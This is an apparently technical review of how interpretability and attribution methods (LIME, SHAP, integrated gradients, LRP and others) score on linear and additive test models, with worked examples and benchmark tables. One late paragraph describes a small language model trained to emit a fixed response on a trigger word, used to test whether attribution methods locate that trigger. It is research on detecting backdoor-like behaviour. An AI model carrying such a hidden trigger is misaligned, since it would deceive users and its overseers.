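Grillo and Montúfar prove a result without these gaps. For every architecture with widths of at least two, there is a region of parameter space with positive volume in which the weights are identifiable among all possible weights, up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct a region in which the weights are not identifiable even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training ends in the identifiable region. They also prove that for most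 architectures, some networks compute functions that no shallower network with generic weights can match, however wide it is, so a tester can't always replace a deep network with an equivalent shallow one and test methods on that.

A less ambitious aim is to recover only the linear function that a network computes near one input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers that return probabilities. Within one linear region, the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is a linear function of the d inputs, with d + 1 unknowns. The method queries the input of interest and d + 1 random points in a small box around it, which gives one more equation than it needs. If the d + 2 equations have a common solution, that solution is the correct local function with probability 1. If they don't,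 the box must extend into another region, so the method halves the box's width and tries again. Without the extra equation, the method could not detect samples from another region, and any such sample would give a wrong answer for at least one pair of classes.

For two classes with N as the log ratio, this method would return 3 and −2 at the input (5, 4). Those are the right local slopes, but neither is one of N's weights, which are 1, −1, 1 and 0 in the first layer and 2 and 1 in the second. In a linear model, the local slopes are the weights, so a linear test can't distinguish a method that recovers local slopes from one that recovers weights, although the two do very different things on a deep network.

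Another response is to look for a description that is the same for all equivalent networks, rather than for particular weights. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates, dropping directions that barely vary or don't affect the next layer. This isolated features relevant to the computation in two toy models, but on two language models, including GPT-2 small, the features were no more interpretable than those from a standard statistical method. So a method designed to ignore the choice of parameters can still succeed on small networks and fail on language models.

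### Attribution methods that agree only on linear models

Attribution methods score input features, so they don't face the problem of equivalent weights. They have a different one, which is that a linear model can't show how they differ. Four common methods illustrate this, each using an input of all zeros as its baseline, the reference point for a feature being absent:

- Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output along it.
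- Integrated gradients does the same with the average slope on the straight path from the baseline to the input.
- Shapley values add the features one at a time to the baseline, record how much each changes the output, and average over all orders.
- Single-feature ablation sets one feature to zero and records how much the output drops.

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the slope along feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so the first two methods both return wᵢxᵢ. Shapley values are also wᵢxᵢ, because adding feature i changes the output by that amount regardless of which other features are present. Removing the feature subtracts wᵢxᵢ, so the ablation score is the same. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves the equivalence for all of these methods except Shapley values, and also for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.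 *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) adds SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The averaging has no effect on a linear model because every copy has the same gradient.

The methods give different scores for the function x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The slopes at that input are 2x₁x₂ = 2 and x₁² = 1, so gradient times input gives 2 and 1. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input. At the point (α, α) they are 2α² and α², and their averages as α goes from 0 to 1 are 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley values average what each feature adds over the two possible orders. The first feature adds nothing, because the output is zero while the other feature is zero, and the second adds 1, so each feature scores 1/2. Ablation gives 1 and 1, since removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0.

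The next table compares these scores with those for the linear model 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the ReLU network N, which compute exactly the same function near the input (2, 1).

| Method | 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1) | N at (2, 1) | x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6, −2 | 6, −2 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 6, −2 | 6, −2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 6, −2 | 5, −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Single-feature ablation | 6, −2 | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

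The middle column differs from the first because ablation and Shapley values also use outputs far from (2, 1). Setting x₁ to zero gives the input (0, 1), where both of N's neurons are off. N's output there is 0, while the linear model's is −2.

None of the four answers for x₁²x₂ is a mistake. Raising x₁ by 1% raises the output by about 2%, which matches gradient times input, and setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output, which matches ablation. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that fourteen methods can be written as different rules for dividing up the effects of single features and of interactions between features. Integrated gradients, for instance, divides an interaction in proportion to the exponents, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 here. A linear function has no interactions, so a linear test can't reveal which rule a method follows.

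The agreement can also give false reassurance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats whether methods agree as a separate and easier question than whether any of them recovers the ground truth. On a linear model with a zero baseline, the methods agree and are all correct, but this is because they cannot give different answers on such a model.

### How much an explanation narrows down the function

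Even a correct explanation may reveal very little about a complicated function. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. It starts with a class of functions that the model might be computing and keeps those that match the model's output at one input. It then keeps only the functions that would also receive the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the class less complex. The paper uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 at random points.

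For linear functions with bounded weights, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. It gives the weights, which together with the output determine the bias, so only one function remains possible, and a single function can't adapt to random labels.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at a single input is never informative about differentiable functions that stay within some distance ε of a linear one, however small ε is. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope at zero is 11 rather than 1. To prove the result, they take the function that best fits the random labels and alter it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, so that it has the required gradient there but the same values at all the labelled points. The same argument works for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

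SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, uses a much larger part of the input space but has a similar problem. Günther and colleagues prove that, given enough labelled points, it is informative about decision trees of limited depth, but that it is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. (A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.) The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at other points without changing that average or those outputs.

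They also prove that SHAP can be correct but uninformative on additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. SHAP returns exactly what each function contributes at the input, relative to that function's average, but this is uninformative if the functions are trees of unlimited depth. A method can therefore score perfectly on such a model while leaving almost everything about its behavior at other inputs unknown.

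These theorems apply to whole classes of functions, and a trained network might be far from the worst case in its class. Gradients become informative again if there is a known limit on how steep the function is, and either a known limit on how fast its slope changes or a guarantee that the explanation changes slowly around the input. But someone has to establish these properties for the network first. They hold automatically in a linear model, because its slope never changes.

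### Limits on explaining a network's internals

Günther and colleagues study explanations of single outputs. Work from 2026 looks for similar limits on explanations of what happens inside a network.

The most general result is a theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that four conditions on a generative AI system and its explanations can't all hold at once. Because people can interpret only short explanations, the paper concludes that one must give up either good performance or complete faithfulness, and it recommends looking for explanations that are useful without being completely faithful. This choice doesn't arise for small linear models, because a list of d weights and a bias is short and describes the model completely.

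Many studies of language models train a second, more readable network to imitate one of the model's layers, and then interpret the features of that network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use formal verification on particular networks to put a guaranteed upper limit on how far the imitation can stray from the original when somebody rewords the input. They get a lower limit by searching for rewordings that make it stray far.

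For a linear model, one line of arithmetic limits how far the recovered model's output can be from the true model's. If the true weights are 3 and −2, the recovered weights are 2.9 and −2.1, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately, because current verifiers can't handle the whole model. The upper and lower limits on the gap between a layer and its imitation both rose in the later layers, so a loose verifier alone can't explain the growing gap. Retraining one imitation network with verification in mind lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording. This is partly due to the language model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. These results are for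 particular networks and don't rule out better imitations.

Completeness is also harder to check. In a linear model, the contributions wᵢxᵢ and the bias must add up to the output, so leaving out a term makes the total wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an analysis of a language model may find a computation that affects the behaviour but miss others that contribute to it. It is then hard to tell whether the computation it found would be enough to produce the behaviour.

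### Linear regression as a model of learning

There is a reasonable case for using linear models as stand-ins for neural networks. *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a forum post that its author calls a "hot take", points out that linear regression models double descent and how performance scales surprisingly accurately, at least for relatively shallow networks.

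Double descent is a pattern in which the error on new data rises as a model gets more parameters, peaks when it has just enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. The formulas for linear regression show the same pattern. With 100 examples, independent features and σ = 1, the earlier formula σ²d/(n − d − 1) gives an expected error of about 1 for 50 features and 98 for 98 features. Beyond 100 features, gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, and the noise contributes σ²n/(d − n − 1), which is 100 for 102 features, about 1 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000. The part of the generating weights that can't be recovered from the data adds further error, which grows with d if the weights' total size is fixed, but near the peak the noise usually accounts for most of the error.

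The post suggests why a nonlinear network might learn this way. It assumes that a network's features occupy separate low-dimensional spaces, the data vary fairly smoothly within each space, the right answer is roughly linear over short distances, and many weight updates affect only a small cluster of similar examples. Under these assumptions, each update is close to a step of linear regression on its own cluster. The author is confident in the four assumptions but much less confident in the model built on them.

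Even if the model is right, it supports linear regression as a theory of learning much more than as a test of interpretability methods. Neither formula contains the generating weights, and the extra error beyond 100 features depends only on the sum of the squared weights. A rule with weights 3 and −2 therefore has the same double descent curve as one with weights −2 and 3. That difference doesn't matter for a theory of learning, which predicts average error, but an interpretability method is supposed to identify which of the two rules a particular model has learned.

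The post also predicts that a collection of different linear regressions, at several levels of detail, would describe a network better than a single one. If so, a method that can't recover the weights of one linear model will probably do poorly on every piece of a network, which is a good reason to run the linear test. But passing the test only shows that a method can recover the weights of one piece. In a real network, the method would also have to find where each piece begins and ends, and how the layers combine to produce it.

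## Explanation tools scored against the coefficients of linear and additive models

LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, explain a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the behaviour of a larger one. This should be easy when the larger model is itself linear. Researchers have checked this with algebra and on dozens of data sets, and the results are harder to interpret than one might expect.

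### What LIME and SHAP return on a linear model

Take f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ again, and suppose that both features are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard version of LIME for tables of numbers does. To explain the output at (1, 7), it goes through these steps:

1. It cuts each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the data. The default is four, so here the bins are −10 to −5, −5 to 0, 0 to 5 and 5 to 10.
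2. It makes 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature, it picks a bin at random and then a value inside that bin.
3. It queries the model on all of them.
4. It recodes each artificial input as ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that lands in the same bin as in the input being explained.
5. It gives less weight to artificial inputs with more zeros. With two features and the default settings, each zero multiplies the weight by about 0.72.
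6. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, and returns that model's coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, given enough artificial inputs, the coefficient for a feature of a linear model settles at

weight × (mean of the feature in the input's own bin − average of its means in the other bins).

For x₁ = 1, the bin's mean is 2.5 and the others average about −0.83, so the coefficient is the weight times the difference, 3 × 3.33 = 10. For x₂ = 7, it is −2 × 10 = −20. Each coefficient is proportional to the right weight, and a feature the model doesn't use gets zero, but the multiplier depends on the feature and its bins. The coefficient for x₁ stays at 10 if x₁ moves from 1 to 4, but becomes −10 if x₁ moves to −1. With five bins, x₁ = 1 falls in the middle one, whose mean of 0 equals the average of the others, so LIME gives the feature with the larger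 weight a score of 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five on a linear model with ten features, all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

The bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights in step 5 fall off, has no effect on the explanation of a linear model, so a test on linear models cannot reveal how the bandwidth affects explanations of nonlinear ones. On a nonlinear model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth.

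KernelSHAP, the most common general-purpose version of SHAP, also perturbs the input, queries the model and fits a weighted linear model. It replaces some of the input's features with values from a background data set instead of using bins, and it weights the samples so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values. For a linear model, the Shapley value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ), where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average in the background data. At (1, 7), SHAP returns 3 and −14 if both averages are zero, but the score for x₁ would be 0 if x₁ averaged 1.

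LIME behaves much more simply without the bins. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a continuous version, C-LIME, that draws artificial inputs from a normal distribution around the real one and fits an ordinary unweighted linear model. They prove that for any function, C-LIME and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) converge to the same answer,

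Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a noisy copy and Σ is the covariance of the noise. They add that on a linear function the answer is proportional to the weights, and call this a sanity check. The formula in fact gives the weights themselves, since the covariance of a with wᵀa is Σw. So at (1, 7) these two methods return 3 and −2.

The pairs (10, −20), (3, −14) and (3, −2) are therefore all correct outputs for the same linear model at the same input.

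### Should a method recover the weights?

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods all, in principle, approximate the model around an input with a simpler one. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and how they measure the fit. To choose between them, the researchers propose that if the model being explained already belongs to the simpler class, a method should return that model exactly for at least one setting of its perturbations.

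By this rule, the methods that add continuous noise to the input (C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient) pass on linear models. The methods that scale the input or switch its features off fail, and they return each weight times its input value. They are integrated gradients, gradient times input, KernelSHAP, occlusion (which removes parts of the input) and a version of LIME without bins.

Han and colleagues tested seven of the eight methods, all but C-LIME, on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of countries. They explained 100 predictions with each method and measured how far the explanations were from the model's weights and from the weights multiplied by the inputs. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient matched the weights, and the other five matched the products. A logistic regression on credit applications gave similar results.

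The failures come from how the surrogate's inputs are encoded. At (1, 7), switching the features of f on and off gives the outputs 0, 3, −14 and −11. If the surrogate's inputs are the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off, its coefficients are 3 and −14, which are the weights multiplied by the input values. If its inputs are the actual perturbed values, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 7) and (1, 7), its coefficients are the weights themselves, 3 and −2. Han and colleagues point out that this change is enough to make all five methods recover the weights. The tester can also recover them by dividing each score by its input value, unless that value is zero.

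A stronger objection to switching features off arises when the simpler class is not linear, and it does not show up on a linear model. Suppose the model is sin(πx), the method fits sine curves, and the input is x = 1. The output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so the method cannot distinguish this model from one that always returns 0. Han and colleagues give a general version of this example and conclude that on/off perturbations are unreliable for continuous data.

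Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a method with access to a linear model's gradient already has the weights. Han and colleagues prove that, for models outside the simpler class, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other. On a network with three hidden layers, methods that switch features on and off did best when the test switched features off, and methods that add noise did best when the test added noise.

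### Scores on forty data sets

The largest tests on real data use the product of weight and input as the ground truth. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) apply each method to the log odds of logistic regression, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability, because the log odds are linear in the inputs. They then compare the method's scores with the terms wⱼxⱼ. They do the same for naive Bayes, which assumes that each feature independently follows its own normal distribution within each class. Its log odds are also a sum with one term per feature, but each term is a curved function of its feature.

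Their small example is a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two inputs, with weights of 0.422 and 0.422 and a bias of 0.69. At (1, 0), the true scores are 0.422 and 0. The model has not learned AND, because it gives every input a better than even chance of "yes", but the scores are still correct because they describe what the model actually does.

The full test covers 20 classification data sets and three methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with those from other rows and averages the change in output. Each method's grade is the rank correlation between the sizes of its scores and the sizes of the true terms. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues repeated the test in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023) on the same 20 data sets and added 20 more with linear regression models.

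| Average rank correlation | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (2023) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (2023) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes (2023) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression (2021) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes (2021) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass a sanity check on linear regression but often fail on the two classifiers. But the log odds of a logistic regression are linear, just like the output of a linear regression, so the shape of the function can't explain the drop from about 0.9 to about 0.2.

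It seems to come from the data. On the six classification data sets with only numerical features, the 2023 results for logistic regression average 0.84 for LIME, 0.68 for SHAP and 0.71 for LPI. On the 14 that include categorical features, such as occupation, all three averages lie between 0.01 and 0.03. Rahnama and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises, though they describe a steady decline rather than a sudden drop.

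Part of the trouble is that the methods and the ground truth define a feature's contribution differently. The benchmark turns each categorical feature into several columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. Suppose a column has a weight of 2 and 90% of rows have a 1 there. For a row with a 0, the ground truth is 2 × 0 = 0, while SHAP correctly returns 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.8, because it compares the value with the column's average. The benchmark counts this as an error. Numerical features are mostly unaffected because the benchmark rescales them to an average of zero.

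This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 test used the same ground truth and its scores were much higher. On the 14 data sets with categorical features, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.39 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2023. On the other six it rose from 0.75 to 0.84. The 2023 test searched more widely for the best model settings and explained the predicted class instead of a fixed one. Changing the class only flips the signs of the importance scores, which doesn't affect the rank correlation.

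The LPI results are also odd. On a linear model, replacing feature j with values from other rows changes the output by wⱼ(x̄ⱼ − xⱼ) on average, which is the SHAP score with the opposite sign. SHAP and LPI should therefore get identical marks when they use the same background data. On a linear regression for earthquake data, however, SHAP scored 0.85 and LPI −0.11. Rahnama and colleagues attribute the overall gap to an advantage on linear regression for methods whose scores add up to the output. Given the algebra, differences in sampling, background data or code are a more likely explanation.

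### The blame problem

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for the difficulty of knowing whether a poor score is due to the explanation or the model. A common test deletes the features that a method marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. In one of the paper's examples, LIME marks a bird's body as important in a photograph, the tester blanks out the body, and the image classifier still labels the photograph "bird". This lowers LIME's score, but the classifier may be behaving strangely because the altered photograph is unlike anything in its training data.

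A model trained on synthetic data may not follow the rule that generated the data, so scoring explanations against that rule can make a good method look wrong. Rahnama argues that, of the kinds of test in use, only those that take their ground truth from an interpretable model avoid this problem. This is the best argument for the linear testbed, where the tester reads the learned weights from the model and bad training can't make a good method look wrong.

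The measure remains suspect because the terms wⱼxⱼ depend on where each feature's scale starts, though Rahnama and colleagues defend them as the only decomposition that the model actually uses. If a model has a weight of 3 per degree, a temperature of 20°C contributes 60. An equivalent model that takes its input in kelvin has the same weight and a lower bias, but the same temperature contributes about 879. SHAP's scores are the same for both models because they measure the distance from the average. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the related point that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated.

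The choice of similarity score also affects how the methods rank. In the 2021 test, LPI came first by rank correlation, while LIME came first by cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Data preparation also affected the results. When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled each feature to a fixed range instead of standardising it, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15 while SHAP's stayed at 0.40, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

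Testers can also control the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a library that draws features from known distributions with adjustable correlations. Exact Shapley values require the model's average output when only some of the features are known. With real data, testers can only estimate these averages, often from very few similar rows. XAI-Bench can compute them from the known distribution and score a method against the result. According to Rahnama and colleagues' summary of its experiments, SHAP did better than LIME on a measure of how well the scores track the effect of removing each feature, and both did badly on data with many irrelevant features.

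Even then, the tester has to choose whether the Shapley values should be true to the model or to the data, as in the earlier example of body mass index. The two choices can give different answer keys for the same weights and data. Suppose the features of 3x₁ − 2x₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8. At (1, 1), treating the features as independent gives Shapley values of 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Using the correlation gives 1 and 0, because knowing x₁ already reveals most of x₂.

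An explainer's error can come from the method as defined or from the code that runs it. A linear model helps separate these because algebra gives the result the method should return, so any difference must come from sampling or from the code. This only works if testers do the algebra first, and the benchmarks with the most data sets did not include that step for SHAP and LPI.

### Additive models with curves and interactions

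In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) object to earlier benchmarks that scored LIME and SHAP directly against regression coefficients. They first convert every method's output into contributions to the prediction. For LIME, they undo its internal rescaling of the data and multiply each coefficient by the input value. For SHAP, they add back the average contribution that SHAP subtracts.

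The test models are sums of terms that may be nonlinear and may involve several features, as in x₁x₂ + 3x₃. An attribution method that scores single features gives no score for the term x₁x₂. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups features that share a term and compares each group's total score with the total contribution of its terms. At (1, 1, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ should add up to 1, and the score for x₃ should be 3.

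Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 such formulas and also trained additive models and additive neural networks on four real data sets. They measured error by cosine distance, which is zero when the vector of estimated contributions points in the same direction as the true one. On the six models trained on tables of data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On a network that classified handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.05 and LIME's was 0.25. On the formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and the size of the interactions grew. LIME failed to return anything for many of the harder formulas, which made its error seem to shrink with more features.

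SHAP's lead owes a lot to the scoring. Bordt and von Luxburg's *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* establishes a close correspondence between Shapley values and additive models, and the match is exact here. If a group of features interacts only within itself, its Shapley values add up to the group's contribution minus its average contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so exact Shapley values would score perfectly on all their models, whatever the interactions. SHAP's remaining error therefore measures how well the software approximates Shapley values. Because only each group's total is scored, the split within a group doesn't matter. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), scores of 5 and −4 would pass as easily as ½ and ½.

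Carmichael and Scheirer also found that an explanation's scores can add up to roughly the right prediction but still be assigned to the wrong features. They argue that if a method does poorly on additive models, it shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more and larger interactions. Their argument seems right for LIME's large errors, which remain after a fair conversion of units.

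### Adding one complication at a time

A linear model and a trained deep network differ in many ways at once, so when a method passes on one and fails on the other, it is hard to tell why. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. Most of the networks have ten inputs, and they score the methods on 1,000 data points in each of five trials.

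The simplest network computes a weighted sum through a layer of ReLUs. In the second, extra yes-or-no features can cancel the effect of the ordinary ones. In the third, a yes-or-no feature switches the weight on an ordinary feature from one value to another. The fourth responds when a feature is exactly zero, as a medical model should if a patient's heart rate is zero. Two more compute AND and OR. The table gives the mean squared error against the expected scores.

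| Network | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Meaningful zero | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
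| OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

The six methods are indistinguishable on the weighted sum but differ when the network computes anything else. Gradient times input fails when a feature's value of zero is meaningful, because it multiplies the slope by that zero. All the methods fail to some degree when features cancel. Lee and colleagues explain that when one feature cancels another in their network, the ReLUs switch off and the gradients vanish, so gradient-based methods assign zero attribution to both features. Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders, does best because it also evaluates the network with only one of the two features present.

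The interaction row needs more care because, as with x₁²x₂ earlier, there is more than one reasonable way to share the credit. Suppose a switch raises the weight on x from 1 to 3, and both the switch and x equal 1. The output is 3, and with a baseline of zero the Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for the switch. If the answer key gives x all 3, those values count as an error.

To test discontinuities, Lee and colleagues use functions like ReLU(x − 100), whose slope jumps at x = 100. This test has no correct attributions to compare against, so they measure how much each method's attributions change when the input changes slightly. Lower is better. Shapley sampling scored 0.8 and the other methods in the table scored about 2. On networks trained to imitate the same behaviour, Shapley sampling scored 1.0, LIME 55 and gradient times input 97.

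The most practical discovery was a bug in Captum, a popular software library. It showed up in a test on a network that is linear up to its last step, where it converts a score for each class into probabilities. Some of the network's features add the same amount to every class score, so they don't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Every method gave them none except DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and its error was 63. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applies a normalisation step to the probabilities when it should apply it to the class scores. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

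With the trained versions of these networks, it is again hard to tell whether an error comes from the method or the network. The network trained on the meaningful zero had a mean squared error of 1.1 in its predictions, so integrated gradients' attribution error of 0.35 could come from either source. For cancellation, integrated gradients surprisingly did better on the trained network than on the handwritten one, with an error of 0.06 instead of 0.175. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. If so, a handwritten network can also make a method look worse than it would on a trained one.

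Their last test uses Llama 3.2, a small language model with one billion parameters, which they trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. The score is the share of the attribution that falls on the trigger word. On a version trained to respond very reliably, removing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time scored 100%, Shapley sampling 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. Integrated gradients had made no measurable error on five of the six networks in the table, but it works by moving gradually from a baseline to the input, and the steps between two words are not themselves words. On a version that responded less reliably, no method scored more than 8%, and it is unclear whether the methods failed to identify the trigger word or the model was responding to something else.

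## Linear experiments in which the correct weights mislead

The tests so far have mostly used a linear model's weights, or the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the right answer. According to research that began in brain imaging, even the exact weights of a well-trained linear model can mislead people about the data. The main example in this research has only two features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

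Suppose that one sensor records a signal y mixed with interference ε, such as a heartbeat, and another sensor picks up only the interference:

x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε.

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives y exactly, so the ideal weights are 1 and −1. x₂ gets a nonzero weight even though it is independent of y, which makes it a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to warn brain researchers against reading too much into weights. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses it to test explanation methods.

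Let y and ε be independent, with variances 1 and 4. A linear model that uses only x₁ can account for 20% of the variance in y, because four fifths of the variance in x₁ is interference. Adding x₂ raises this to 100%, which justifies giving both features equally large weights.

The interference largely determines the direction of the weights. If the second sensor picks up the interference at a tenth of the strength, so that x₂ = 0.1ε, the ideal weights are 1 and −10. If x₂ = −ε, they are 1 and 1. The second sensor carries no signal in either case. If some of the signal also reaches it, so that x₂ = ½y + ε, the ideal weights are 2 and −2, which point in the same direction as the original 1 and −1. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights alone can't show which part of the input carries the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, non-zero weights on both channels show only that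 the signal is present in at least one of them.

The effect doesn't require perfect cancellation. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ in their average x₁ but not in their average x₂, and the noise in the two features is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

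### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the measurements. To find out where the signal is, they recommend looking at the activation pattern instead, which describes how strongly the model's output shows up in each measurement. For a model with one output, the pattern is

a = Cov(x)w / Var(wᵀx),

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of Cov(x)w is the covariance between one feature and the model's output.

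In the sensor example, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives

5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0.

The output is y, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second entry is Var(ε) − Var(ε), which is zero whatever the variances.

Haufe and colleagues think the choice between filter and pattern depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which brain regions are involved in a function, and large filter weights could point to the wrong tissue. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate mainly needs accurate predictions, so the filter is the right choice.

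When the features are uncorrelated, each entry of Cov(x)w is the weight times the feature's variance, so the filter and the pattern pick out the same features. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ with independent features of variance one, Cov(x)w is (3, −2). At a correlation of 0.8 it is (1.4, 0.4). The second entry is positive because x₁ tends to rise when x₂ does, and the resulting increase in 3x₁ is on average larger than the decrease in −2x₂.

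The pattern also misses some facts about a model. Haufe and colleagues note that for an ordinary least-squares fit, the covariance of each feature with the target gives the same pattern, so one can calculate it without looking at the model. The two earlier models with weights (1, 1) and (2, 0), trained on data in which x₂ = x₁, have the same pattern but give different outputs at (1, 0).

The zero for x₂ in the sensor example also depends on the model having removed the interference completely. Suppose a model ignores x₂ and uses the best weight for x₁ alone, which is 0.2. Then the pattern, Cov(x)w, is (1, 0.8), so x₂ gets a high score even though the model doesn't use it and it is unrelated to the target. The pattern still correctly describes how each feature covaries with the model's output, which now contains interference, but it would be a poor guide to the weights or the signal.

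### The limit-of-simplicity argument

Kindermans and colleagues use the sensor example to criticise three methods for explaining image classifiers: DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their argument has four premises:

1. A linear model is a simple neural network.
2. A method for explaining neural networks should work reliably in the limit of simplicity, which is the linear model.
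3. The correct explanation in the sensor example points to the signal, which is only in x₁.
4. The three methods also give credit to x₂.

They conclude that it is a cause for concern that people use these methods on networks with millions of parameters.

The first premise is uncontroversial, and the fourth follows from algebra. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp differ from the gradient only in how they treat ReLUs. A linear model has no ReLUs, so both return its weights. The basic version of LRP returns each weight times its input. The table gives these and other scores at the input (3, 2), where y = 1, ε = 2 and the output is 1. For the Shapley values that use the correlation, y and ε are normally distributed.

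| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided BackProp | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, and Shapley values that ignore the correlation | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values that use the correlation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Signal estimated from the pattern | 1 | 0 |

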